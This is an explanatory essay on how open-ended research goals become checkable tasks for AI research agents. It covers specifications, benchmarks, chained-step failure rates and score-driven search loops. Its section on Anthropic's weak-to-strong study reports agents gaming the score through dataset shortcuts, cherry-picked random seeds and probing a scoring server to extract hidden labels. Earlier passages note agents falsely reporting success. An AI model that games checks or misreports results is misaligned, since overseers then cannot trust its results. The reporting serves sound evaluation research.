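# Turning open-ended scientific goals into checkable tasks for AI agents

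## What does it take to turn "do science" into a task an agent can be given?

A research agent is an AI system that plans a study, runs code or experiments, and reports the results over many steps with little human help. Most current ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), uses a looser definition, in which the system rather than a person must choose the next action in at least one stage of research. Some agents only propose hypotheses or only write code, while others go from an idea to a finished manuscript. About two decades ago, before large language models, the "Robot Scientist" project automated the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics. It logged its hypotheses in machine-readable form so that outsiders could audit each claim. Ding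 and colleagues argue that the newer agents can also search and experiment but lack this built-in checking.

Anyone who wants an agent to do research has to write a task specification, a statement of what the agent must do, what it can use, what limits it must work within, and how a checker will judge whether it succeeded. The checker can be a program, a proof checker, an experiment, a person, or an AI judge (a language model that grades work).

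### Ill-structured problems

"Do science" fails as an instruction for reasons that computer scientists understood long before current AI systems. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six characteristics of a well-structured problem. There is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical procedure for applying it. A single description, which Simon called a problem space, can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. It can also represent the moves between states and anything the solver might learn along the way. If the solver has to act on the outside world, the description must reflect the relevant laws of nature with complete accuracy. All of this must take only a practicable amount of computation and search. A problem that lacks some of this structure is ill-structured.

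"Do science" doesn't specify an end state, because nobody can describe a discovery before it is made. It doesn't specify the allowed moves either, since a scientist may build a new instrument or change the question halfway through, and it provides no test of success. It also covers many different tasks. *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987) includes among them formulating problems, finding laws hidden in data, inventing new representations, designing experiments and inventing instruments. A checker for one of these is of little use for the others.

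Simon did not rule out machines doing such work. He argued that almost all problems in the world are ill-structured and become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". His main example is an architect who starts with a client's needs and a budget, but no test for a good house. She defines the problem as she works, dividing the design into a floor plan and a structure, then the structure into supports, roofing and utilities. When she reaches the heating system, she recalls that it must keep the house at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, which gives her a well-structured problem for a while. Designing the whole house remains an ill-structured problem, because solutions to the parts can conflict and a late decision can undo a requirement she met earlier, sometimes without her noticing.

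Simon granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them. He did not accept that the preparation is therefore the real problem solving and the rest clerical work, because then only the first of several similar tasks would give a person any trouble. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, reviewed over four decades of later research and supported Simon's claim that the same principles cover all problems, but added that they apply differently to less structured ones. For research agents, Simon's concession about effort matters more than his counterargument, because a person who writes a good specification has already done part of the research. The agent's score is no evidence that the agent could have done that part itself.

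Even chess is partly like this. "Best move" has an exact meaning, but finding the best move takes far too much computation, so chess programs maximize an approximate evaluation function. The highest-scoring move may not be the one that wins. The evaluation function is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal.

### Why anyone wants a check

Training is the most mechanical reason a task needs a check. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and shifts toward those that earn a reward, and something has to produce that reward repeatedly without human involvement. This can work well in formal mathematics, where a proof assistant accepts or rejects each attempted proof. Ding and colleagues describe a line of theorem-proving systems whose developers built that verdict into training and search. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing systems, also needs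 a check because systems can't be compared without grades.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) connects delegating work to an AI agent with what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which someone hands a task to another party whose motives may differ from their own. The paper gives open-ended research as its example of a task that is hard to verify. Whoever delegates it must either place a lot of trust in the agent or do the labor-intensive work of overseeing it. The paper proposes splitting a task until each piece can be reliably checked. *DelegateEval* (2026) points out that this requires planning the proof of completion before the work starts.

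An agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for checking its results. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) tested agents on complete research workflows. Few of the required claims met their success criteria, and the agents often reported success on claims that did not. This evidence is preliminary because the test covered only two tasks, each run twice.

An agent can also exploit a check to get a high score without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking. The score can still come from a genuine run. Fabrication, by contrast, means reporting results, runs or sources that do not exist or that contradict the record, for instance by copying a figure from the paper the agent was supposed to reproduce.

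### The parts of a full specification

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, give one of the most complete templates. They asked ten scientists, mostly from US Department of Energy laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, and then had agents attempt them. Each task specification has seven parts:

- the research direction, with the background knowledge the agent needs to pursue it
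- what stays fixed, such as the experimental setting, so that the results remain comparable with the original paper
- what the agent may vary, such as the method
- the success conditions, which the scientist sets
- the deliverables: a paper, the code behind it and the logs of every run
- required conduct, for example that each number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs
- computing resources and operating limits

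The list matches Simon's fairly well. The success conditions correspond to his test, and the room to vary corresponds to his moves. Required conduct has no counterpart in Simon's list, presumably because in 1973 nobody had reason to worry about programs making false reports.

The scientists described each direction in two or three sentences, an AI agent drafted the full document, and the scientists corrected it line by line, making 112 edits. One draft called for improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. For the top grade, the final version requires the new method to match the best error of two older methods on each of four functions, using at most half the measurements. Other edits loosened the text. One draft item, which could have led a grader to mark down good work, asked whether the agent had grounded its method in the literature on a single family of techniques. The scientist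 widened this to physics, chemistry and applied mathematics.

*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a method description not ready if two competent people could make materially different choices about the core of the method, with no evidence for which one the writer intended. Routine matters such as file paths can stay open. Agents seldom notice gaps in the core method unaided. The best of 13 language models found only 9.6 percent of real gaps collected from reproducibility reports and software issue threads. When told where the gap was, the same model produced a suitable question or search for the missing information 80.6 percent of the time.

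Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SCICONVBENCH*, found something similar for simulation problems, where a model could question a simulated user before writing the final specification. The best model resolved 52.7 percent of the fluid-mechanics requests with missing information, and models often filled in a missing value without telling the user. An agent given an incomplete specification may therefore finish the work but answer a slightly different question.

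### A worked example: the battery electrolyte

Suppose a laboratory wants an agent to "find a better battery electrolyte", the liquid that carries ions between a battery's electrodes. "Better" might mean faster charging, longer life, a lower price or less risk of fire. The table narrows the goal one step at a time. The example and all its numbers are invented.

| The task becomes | What someone can now check | What drops out |
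|---|---|---|
| Find a liquid that conducts ions better | Which of two candidates conducts better | Stability over hundreds of charges, cost, fire risk |
| Measure conductivity in one agreed computer simulation at 25 °C | A program returns a figure, with no laboratory work | Impurities, reactions at the electrodes, whatever the simulation models badly |
| Reach 12 units, where the standard mixture reaches 10 | Pass or fail | A mixture that reaches 11 and lasts twice as long |
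| Pick from 5,000 listed ingredients and learn from 2,000 measured mixtures, with 300 more kept back | Whether the agent's predictions hold for mixtures it has never seen | Any molecule that is not on the list |
| Finish within 48 hours on one computer and submit the recipe and the logs | Whether two agents succeeded on the same budget | Slow ideas, and the reason why the winning mixture works |

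The 300 mixtures in the fourth step are held-out test data, which the agent may not see or train on. Without them, an agent that had memorized the other 2,000 would look as good as one that had learned something general.

The second step requires more decisions than it first appears to. Somasekharan and colleagues break a well-posed simulation task into nine components: the objective, the geometry, the governing physical model, the material properties, the boundary conditions, the initial conditions, the numerical controls, the outputs and the tool settings. Here the laboratory must specify, among other things, the size of the simulated box, the equations for the forces between molecules, the salt concentration and the time step. If it leaves out the salt concentration, two agents may choose different values, and nobody can compare their results.

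Some items in the right-hand column are easier to recover than others. A price ceiling would bring back cost, and a program could look up the price. A second simulation could bring back stability, though it would take more computing time and the laboratory would have less reason to believe the result. The reason the mixture works is harder to recover because no single number captures it, so someone has to read the explanation.

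This is a question of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. The final task is a good test of whether a liquid conducts well in this simulation, but that is only weak evidence that it is a better electrolyte. An agent could pass without cheating by proposing a liquid that ruins the electrodes in a day.

### Four families of check

The easiest check to run is a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call a problem outcome-gradable if its result can be scored without judging how the agent reached it. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score runs from 0, no better than the weak model, to 1, as good as a strong model trained on the correct answers. Wen and colleagues removed those answers from the agents' workspace, and a remote server scored each submission.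 The agents could submit as often as they liked, which allows hill-climbing, where an agent makes many small trials against a fixed score and keeps whatever raises it. Designing a score can be hard, even when running it is easy. The team put substantial effort into making its datasets resistant to shortcuts, and it expects evaluation design to become the main bottleneck in this kind of research.

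A second family of checks compares the work with a proof or a known result. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formal argument. Replication means repeating a published study to see whether it gives the same result; in the electrolyte case, the agent might have to reproduce the published conductivity of a familiar mixture. A laboratory measurement also belongs here, but it costs much more. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that if the answer is known, an agent with internet access may look it up, and if it is unknown, there may be nothing to compare the agent's answer with. Abram proposes using problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify, which restricts the science one can ask for.

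A rubric grades a piece of work against a list of separate conditions, each answered yes or no (or scored), and doesn't require an answer known in advance. Lee and colleagues used rubrics because their problems had no reference solution, and no agent met every condition. An electrolyte rubric might require the agent to run the standard mixture under identical settings and to test its explanation against a rival one. These conditions restore some of what the single number left out. An AI judge can grade the items, but people must write or at least correct them, and the lists can get long. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers, has 8,316 separately graded items, according to Abram.

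Expert judgement takes the most resources. Abram doubts that a single score can capture the quality of a theoretical explanation, since an explanation can be mathematically correct but physically implausible, unclear or already known. A specialist can weigh these qualities against each other and spot problems that nobody thought to include in the grading criteria. A battery chemist might quickly see that the winning mixture would damage the electrodes, but no laboratory could ask her to grade all of the thousands of attempts in a training run.

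## How is a research project split into subtasks, and who decides the split?

A research project contains many tasks like the electrolyte one, and someone has to decide where each task ends and what output the next one needs from it. Developers usually decide this when they build a research agent. Benchmark designers decide it when they turn published research into test items, and a funding agency may decide it for a whole country's laboratories.

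### Pipelines with fixed stages

Most automated systems split a project into the steps of producing a scientific paper: idea, plan, code, experiment, analysis, manuscript, and review. The best-known early example is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI released in 2024. It generated ideas, coded and ran the experiments, and wrote a paper, which a simulated reviewer graded. Its 2025 successor aimed to produce manuscripts good enough for a conference workshop.

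In a chain like this, the idea stage produces a proposal, the coding stage a program, the experiment stage a set of result files, and the writing stage a manuscript. The checks vary in strength. A crash immediately reveals a broken program, but a program that runs without errors may still test something other than the proposed idea, and a reviewer who reads only the manuscript can't detect the mismatch.

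Ding and colleagues recorded what outsiders can inspect in 24 working systems. Code is available for 83 percent of them, but only 38 percent come with the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance elements) needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems operate in a closed loop, feeding results into the next round without a person. In seven, the loop consists of mechanical re-runs, and in another the developers claim validation without an outside check. The only one with external validation inside the loop predates large language models.

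Qiushi Engine, built at Zhejiang University, is a more recent design with more checks inside the process. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe its three phases in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*. The system first reads the task and the relevant sources and forms a plan. It then writes code, runs experiments and repairs what fails. Finally, it assembles the report, the code and the result files. It can return to planning when an approach fails or reopen an experiment while writing the report.

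After each substantive step, Qiushi Engine stores a summary of what it learned, the evidence it inspected and what is still unresolved. It also stores a hand-off, which names the next task, the current phase and a state such as "Repair" or "Verify". Agents working on later steps can look up why earlier agents made their choices. Across 40 test projects, the system entered the Repair state 184 times. Before it finishes, it checks whether the code and output files support the claims in the report. All of these checks are internal, so if the system misreads a requirement at the start, the mistake may pass every check.

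### Tasks made from published papers

Benchmark designers can also start from finished research. Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *EXP-Bench* by turning 51 influential machine-learning papers with public code, all from two leading 2024 conferences, into 461 tasks. A language model extracted a research question, a method and an expected outcome from each paper, and an AI agent then searched the code for the scripts that had produced the result. The pipeline ran those scripts in a clean environment and compared the output with the paper. If the output did not match, the task went back for another attempt. A person then checked the finished task against the source material.

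The agent being tested receives the question, an outline of the method and the code repository without the files that would reveal the answer. It must design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. Kon and colleagues divided the reference solutions into 12,737 subtasks that can be graded separately, about 28 per task. An AI judge first searches the agent's logs for forbidden shortcuts, such as opening the original paper or inserting made-up data. It then grades the design, the code and the conclusion against the reference, and a separate program tests whether the code runs.

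In this arrangement, the original researchers unintentionally made most of the decisions about the split when they chose what to publish. Kon and colleagues note that papers present a polished account and often leave out intermediate steps. The pipeline can recover settings from the code, but not the time researchers spent on questions that turned out to be wrong. Every task therefore starts from a question that someone has already found worth asking and answerable.

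*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the research process, with 11 benchmarks and over 2,400 problems. In some of these, an agent must rerun experiments from existing papers. For two sets of complete projects, software instead identifies trends in highly cited papers on language processing, and a language model proposes little-explored directions. Human experts then keep the proposals that are scientifically valid and feasible. Each project has a hypothesis, instructions on what to vary, compare and measure, and a rubric that human annotators revised so that every item is necessary for a valid study. The designers simplified the projects in one set to keep them tractable, but left those in the other, E2E-Bench-Hard, at full complexity.

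In both benchmarks, agents did much better on individual parts of a project than on the whole. In EXP-Bench, agents scored 20 to 35 percent on single aspects such as design or implementation, but got everything correct and running in only 0.5 percent of experiments. In AstaBench, the average score for research steps reached about 70 percent, but the best agent finished every step in only 1 percent of projects. These results are dated, and the EXP-Bench agents ran on models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old.

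### The arithmetic of chained steps

Multiplication explains much of the gap. Suppose the electrolyte project has seven steps, from setting up the simulation to writing the report, and an agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time (the numbers are invented). If the failures are independent, the chance that all seven succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

More than half the projects will contain at least one failed step, even though each step looks fairly reliable. For 90 percent of projects to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 98.5 percent of the time.

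If the agent notices and fixes half of its failures, each step ends up succeeding 95 percent of the time, and the whole chain succeeds about 70 percent of the time. Checking after every step therefore helps more than checking once at the end, as long as the checks catch real errors.

An average can also hide a weak step. Six steps at about 98 percent and one at 40 percent still average 90 percent, but the chance of completing all seven falls to about 36 percent. However, if the failures cluster in the same few difficult projects, more projects will be completed than multiplying the steps' success rates suggests.

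Bragg and colleagues calculated that an agent with a 70 percent chance of success on each of ten steps in their benchmark would complete all ten about 3 percent of the time, somewhat more than the 1 percent they observed.

On E2E-Bench-Hard, Qiushi Engine met 416 of 507 rubric items (82 percent) and completed 4 of the 40 projects in full (10 percent). The projects had 12.7 items on average. If each item had an independent 82 percent chance of being met, about 8 percent of projects would be completed, which is close to the actual rate. Li, Yang and colleagues give about 3 percent as the best earlier rate on this set, or about one project in 40, so Qiushi Engine completed roughly three more.

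Qiushi Engine was usually good at obtaining data, implementing the main method and producing a report, but it missed requirements for repeated runs or statistical tests in 16 projects and for ablations in eight. An ablation removes one component at a time to see how much each contributes. This work usually comes late in a project, when the budget of steps is running out. Some failures also caused others. A project on extracting medication details from clinical text required two particular language models that the system could not access, so every item that depended on them failed too, and the project met only 54 percent of its rubric.

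Across the 40 projects, the score barely correlated with the number of steps or the amount of text processed. One project met every item in 20 steps, while another needed 79 steps and 25 repairs to do the same.

Full completion is a harsh standard, since a project that lacks a statistical test may still contain useful work. But it is the standard that matters if nobody plans to check the result. Someone who uses an agent with an 82 percent item score still has to find out which 18 percent of the items it missed.

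### A public programme: the Genesis Mission

The US government faces the same problem on a national scale. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The mission, led by the Department of Energy, aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. That goal is open-ended because it doesn't define what would count as a doubling.

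The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* breaks the goal into 26 challenges, most of them a page long. Each page describes the problem, how AI could help, why the department is suited to the work and how the country would benefit. The format does not include a test of success, and only three challenges set a target as a percentage or a multiple.

| Challenge | Target | What a checker would still need to know |
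|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Schedules at least 2 times faster, operating costs cut by more than 50% | Which reactors, and which year, to compare with |
| Electric grid | Decisions 20 to 100 times faster, electricity cost and reliability at least 10% better | Which decisions count, and how to combine cost with reliability |
| Production and safety in the nuclear weapons complex | Planning and documentation time cut by over 50% | Whether the faster safety reviews are as thorough |

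Six more challenges have rough figures. The goal of one is to shorten the response to nuclear threats from "days to hours", and the goal of another is to speed up the industrial production of biofuels and other bioproducts "by orders of magnitude". The other 17 have no such figure, but some can still be checked. For example, the goal of the quantum algorithms challenge is a provable advantage over ordinary computers, which a proof can establish without a numerical target. The goal of the autonomous laboratories challenge is harder to check, because almost any busy laboratory could claim an "unprecedented rate and scale" of exploration.

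IFP, a think tank that works on science policy, found that the challenges came largely from existing projects at the department's 17 national laboratories. It also found that the department's call for proposals listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges. IFP recommended choosing fewer challenges and attaching measurable outcomes to them, such as how far electricity costs should fall. Instead, the list had grown to 33 challenges by July 2026. FedScoop reported that some of the additions were subsets of existing challenges and others were entirely new, such as using AI agents to search decades of space data.

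Some individual projects have clearer numbers than the challenges above them. According to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), the programme had 297 projects by October, including one that will simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) includes a project to expand a database of RNA structures five-fold, although few of the other descriptions include a number. Software can count scenarios and database entries, but these counts are fairly distant proxies for the challenges' goals. A team could simulate its billion scenarios without making electricity cheaper or bringing the challenge any closer to its 10 percent target.

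### Can agents write the specification themselves?

If writing the specification is such a large part of the work, handing it to an agent would help. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested this at Meta with a system called AutoBenchmark. Building a benchmark is a demanding form of specification, because the agent has to decide what to measure, write the tasks, supply the evidence and set the grading criteria.

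An agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model built sets of ten research tasks and revised each set over ten iterations. In each iteration, Muse Spark 1.1 and a weaker model, Muse Glimmer, attempted the tasks, and the agent could read their attempts and scores. Nvidia's Nemotron also attempted the tasks, but the agent never saw its results, so its scores showed whether the tasks were hard in general or only for the two models whose results the agent saw. Claude Opus 5 attempted only the best version from each run.

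Li, Jin and colleagues varied how much a person directed the work:

- no direction, so that the agent chose its own subject
- one sentence saying what the benchmark should measure
- a detailed specification, together with a list of sources the agent could build on
- the same detailed start, plus written advice between iterations

One subject was whether an AI system can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. The table shows the average scores on the best version from each run. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark, which is better as long as the tasks are valid.

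| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent's own subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and chosen sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

One sentence made little difference for the first three models. It helped more with a second subject, whether an AI system can avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed, lowering scores by up to 13.8 points. The detailed specification lowered these three models' scores by 28 to 46.5 points across both subjects. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 98 to 65.9 on the first subject but only to 84.4 on the second.

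The figure for no direction comes from one run, in which the agent also chose a different subject, so the drop of 28 to 46.5 points partly reflects the change of subject. The comparison between one sentence and a detailed specification is cleaner because the subject stays the same. But the people who wrote the detailed specification also chose the sources, so it is unclear whether the specification or the sources mattered more.

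The test of advice during the work is better controlled. It used a third subject, finding bugs that quietly worsen an AI model's training. After five iterations the agent had stalled, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. Li, Jin and colleagues then split the run into two branches, one with advice and one without. In the first, a person told the agent to use jobs lasting several hours, build the tasks from complete files instead of excerpts, and grade solutions by how the repaired code behaved. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version from that branch, compared with 88.1 in the branch without advice. For Nemotron, the scores were 48.8 with advice and 83.8 without.

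All this advice concerned what the tasks should contain and how to grade them, not how agents should organize their work. Wen and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that prescribing workflows hindered their agents, while assigning research directions helped.

The scores alone could not have guided any of these runs. Every model scores near 100 whether a benchmark leaks its answers or is too easy, and every model fails whether a task is broken, impossible or just very hard. An agent that only tries to lower the scores could succeed by writing impossible tasks. AutoBenchmark has two safeguards against this. First, the agent's reference solution must score at least 0.9 out of 1 under the agent's own grading program. AI judges then review each version for construct validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and give an overall verdict. The next iteration can build only on a version that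 passes all four criteria and the overall verdict.

The judges found defects that the scores could not have revealed. In one version, notes in the evidence files gave away the answers. Another included well-known programming bugs that the models had probably memorized. In a third, the agent cited a textbook chapter on causal inference, but the file it had saved was a university homepage. In the detailed run on reviewer criticism, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but a judge found it infeasible. The agent went back to the third version and reached a valid score of 43.5 three iterations after the rejected version. In the run without direction, Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions, although the first failed all five criteria and the third failed only two.

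Muse Spark 1.1 built the benchmarks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the quality, so a mistake it tends to make could go unnoticed in all four roles. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 provide an independent check on difficulty, but not on whether the tasks measure what they should.

Li, Jin and colleagues expect these results to change as models become more capable, and they propose repeating the experiment to track this. They are less certain about the choice of subject, and describe deciding which problems are meaningful and worth making difficult as "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate".

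## When can a research goal be reduced to a single score?

Once a person has chosen the problem, an agent can hill-climb unattended if there is a number to improve. It proposes a change, runs it, and keeps the change if the score improves. Nobody has to read the code or judge the idea between attempts, so the agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

### The loop in practice

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, released a very small version of the loop called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent tries to improve the program that trains a small language model on a single graphics processor. According to techntrek (2026), the project has three files. The agent may edit only the training script, and may not change the file that loads the data, install new software or alter the evaluation. A person writes the third file, which contains the agent's instructions.

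Every run lasts five minutes and ends with the same measurement, validation bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. The measure stays comparable even if the agent changes the model's vocabulary. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* credits much of the design's success to the fixed time limit, which allows a fair comparison between changes as different as a new architecture and a new batch size. At about 12 runs an hour, the agent can try roughly 100 changes overnight.

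AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of programs instead of a single current best. A language model writes variations on some of the better ones, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the promising ones join the population. This makes the search less likely to get stuck, because a program that is second best today may lead to a better one after a few more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a well-known method from 1969 needs 49. Here the score is almost the same as the goal, because a program can count the multiplications and confirm that the answer is right.

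Another group at Google used a similar loop to write scientific software. Apolo's *The AI Grad Student* traces the term "scorable tasks", meaning scientific problems with a clear number to optimize, to this work by Aygün and colleagues. Dorfman and Brenner (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software*, announced expert-level results on six such tasks, in fields including genomics, public health and neuroscience. Choosing the problems took judgement that the search itself did not require, since the team looked for areas where progress was slow and where at least one of its own scientists wanted the answer.

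| System | What the agent changes | Score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | One training script | Bits per byte after five minutes of training | Changes that pay off only in longer runs or on other hardware |
| AlphaEvolve, on the matrix problem | A program that searches for multiplication procedures | Number of multiplications | Additions, memory use, rounding errors |
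| Google's scorable tasks | Scientific software | Usually accuracy, such as the error of a forecast | Whether the software captures why the data look as they do |

### What the goal has to provide

The score has to take little time and compute to produce. If each autoresearch run took five hours instead of five minutes, the agent could test only one or two changes a night. This requirement loosens somewhat when the agent needs fewer attempts. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) presents a system that runs the same loop with far fewer attempts, so it can take on tasks where a single training run takes several hours.

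It also has to be repeatable. Suppose that a useless change has a 5 percent chance of beating the current best through luck alone (the figure is invented). An agent that tries 100 useless changes will then keep at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

Repeating each run with different random seeds and averaging the results makes such accidents rarer, but each step then costs several times as much.

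Even a perfectly repeatable score becomes less informative as the agent uses it. An agent that picks the best of 100 scripts on the same validation text is partly selecting for scripts that happen to suit that text. Checking the result therefore requires held-out data that the loop never uses, not even to compute a score.

Finally, the score has to track the goal. The simulated electrolyte score tracked its goal only weakly. The loop cannot test how well the two match because it has access only to the score.

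### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

The most detailed test of such a loop on a real research problem is the April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise models that know more than they do. In the study, a small language model (the weak teacher) stands in for the people, and a larger one (the student) stands in for the system they supervise.

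The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when trained on the correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent (both numbers are invented). A PGR of 0.23 then means the student reaches 60 + 0.23 × 20 = 64.6 percent, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4 percent. A student that ends up worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

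Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23 on a dataset where the model must predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same dataset for five days. Each had its own workspace and a rough research direction, and they shared findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a total of 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

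This is a large gain, but the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is a score on data the agents had been tuning against.

In one of the more unusual methods, which reached 0.75, the agent checked how well each of the teacher's labels fitted the larger model's internal representation of the examples, then trained the model on the best-fitting half. Wen and colleagues describe this method as alien, but they could still follow the reasoning. Checking the agents' solutions also took them far less time than coming up with them would have. They expect solutions to become harder to follow and check if developers reward agents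 only for results, and say science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing".

PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap. If the teacher and the ceiling are only two points apart, a PGR of 0.97 is a gain of less than two points of accuracy. Computing PGR also requires the correct answers, which nobody will have when supervising a system that knows more than they do. The score is useful for developing methods on problems people can already solve, in the hope that the methods will also work on problems they can't.

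### How far the gains carried

To test whether the agents had learned something general, Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods to two new datasets, in which a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics or programming problem is correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student perform worse on programming. It relied heavily on the larger model's untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code.

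A trial on Anthropic's production systems was less successful. The team applied one of the methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and gained 0.5 points on a test of helpfulness, which is within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, while the best method scored 0.97. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and trains the student on corrected labels. It needs the larger model to have clear preferences of its own, and on the production data those preferences were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting the preferences would have helped. The trial provides little evidence about the other methods because it tested only one, in one simple attempt, but it fits the pattern from the programming data. The agents' methods exploited features of the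 models and data they were developed on, and stopped helping where those features were missing.

### Directions and workflows

The research directions that helped the agents were only rough starting points. One agent began with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another with ways to reweight the training data. Without such directions, the nine agents quickly converged on a few ideas, mostly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made slower progress, and their final score was a little under three times the human baseline.

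Wen and colleagues measured this narrowing by having Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families and calculating the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly items are spread across categories. For nine agents, the entropy ranges from zero, when all work in the same family, to log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, when each works in a different one. The entropy stayed high when agents were assigned directions.

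The prescribed workflow that hindered the agents required them to propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a quick test, train in full and analyze the results, in that order. This made them run full training even when an idea rested on an untested assumption. Without this workflow, the agents tended to test the assumption first with a small experiment. Giving them a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also hindered them, because many ideas that sounded sensible did not work. These observations come from development runs, not controlled comparisons at full scale.

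The same runs showed a weakness of evolutionary search. A search that uses only the final score may abandon a whole approach after one attempt fails badly. An agent that reads the training logs may find that a bad setting caused the failure, correct it and get a strong result. Even when methods are ranked by score alone, the score can be a poor guide to what to try next.

### How the agents gamed the score

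The team's precautions against shortcuts included balancing correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty. The agents found shortcuts anyway, and none of the researchers had predicted them:

- On the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer.
- On the programming data, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which of those models was more often correct.
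- Also on the programming data, agents wrote tests and ran the solutions, which told them the right labels directly.
- Agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next round.
- Agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction on one example and checking whether the score rose or fell.

The last trick works because each example has only two possible labels. If changing a single prediction raises the score, the new label is correct. The agents used it on the five examples they were least sure about.

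Limiting the number of submissions helped only at extreme settings, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. At more practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and kept using the same tricks. Fixing individual loopholes led them to find new ones. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that exploited loopholes. It used the mathematics and programming data only to test whether methods transferred.

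The shortcuts in the data are harder to deal with than the tampering. Wen and colleagues had set aside test problems that were harder or came from different sources, expecting shortcuts to fail on them. But the most common answer to a mathematics problem is usually right in a new competition too, so that shortcut still worked. They recommend using several datasets during the search and then testing the resulting methods on entirely new ones.

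The researchers expect evaluation design to become the bottleneck because the agents produced many ideas easily, while the researchers had to work out which gains were real. Anthropic also stresses that the team chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it has a single objective measure of success.

Researchers disagree about how much alignment research could take this form. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, lists several areas that already have a usable measure, including weak-to-strong training and the automated auditing of finished models. For other areas, he would write a rubric, let agents optimize it, and refine it until it becomes hard to game. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less confident. They argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of the field consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and that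 automating them could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to cause harm. PGR doesn't settle this disagreement, since both sides could accept that it works where correct answers exist.

### Scoring several tests at once

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a broader score in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They picked ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, such as deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method to reduce it in a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a search could last up to 48 hours.

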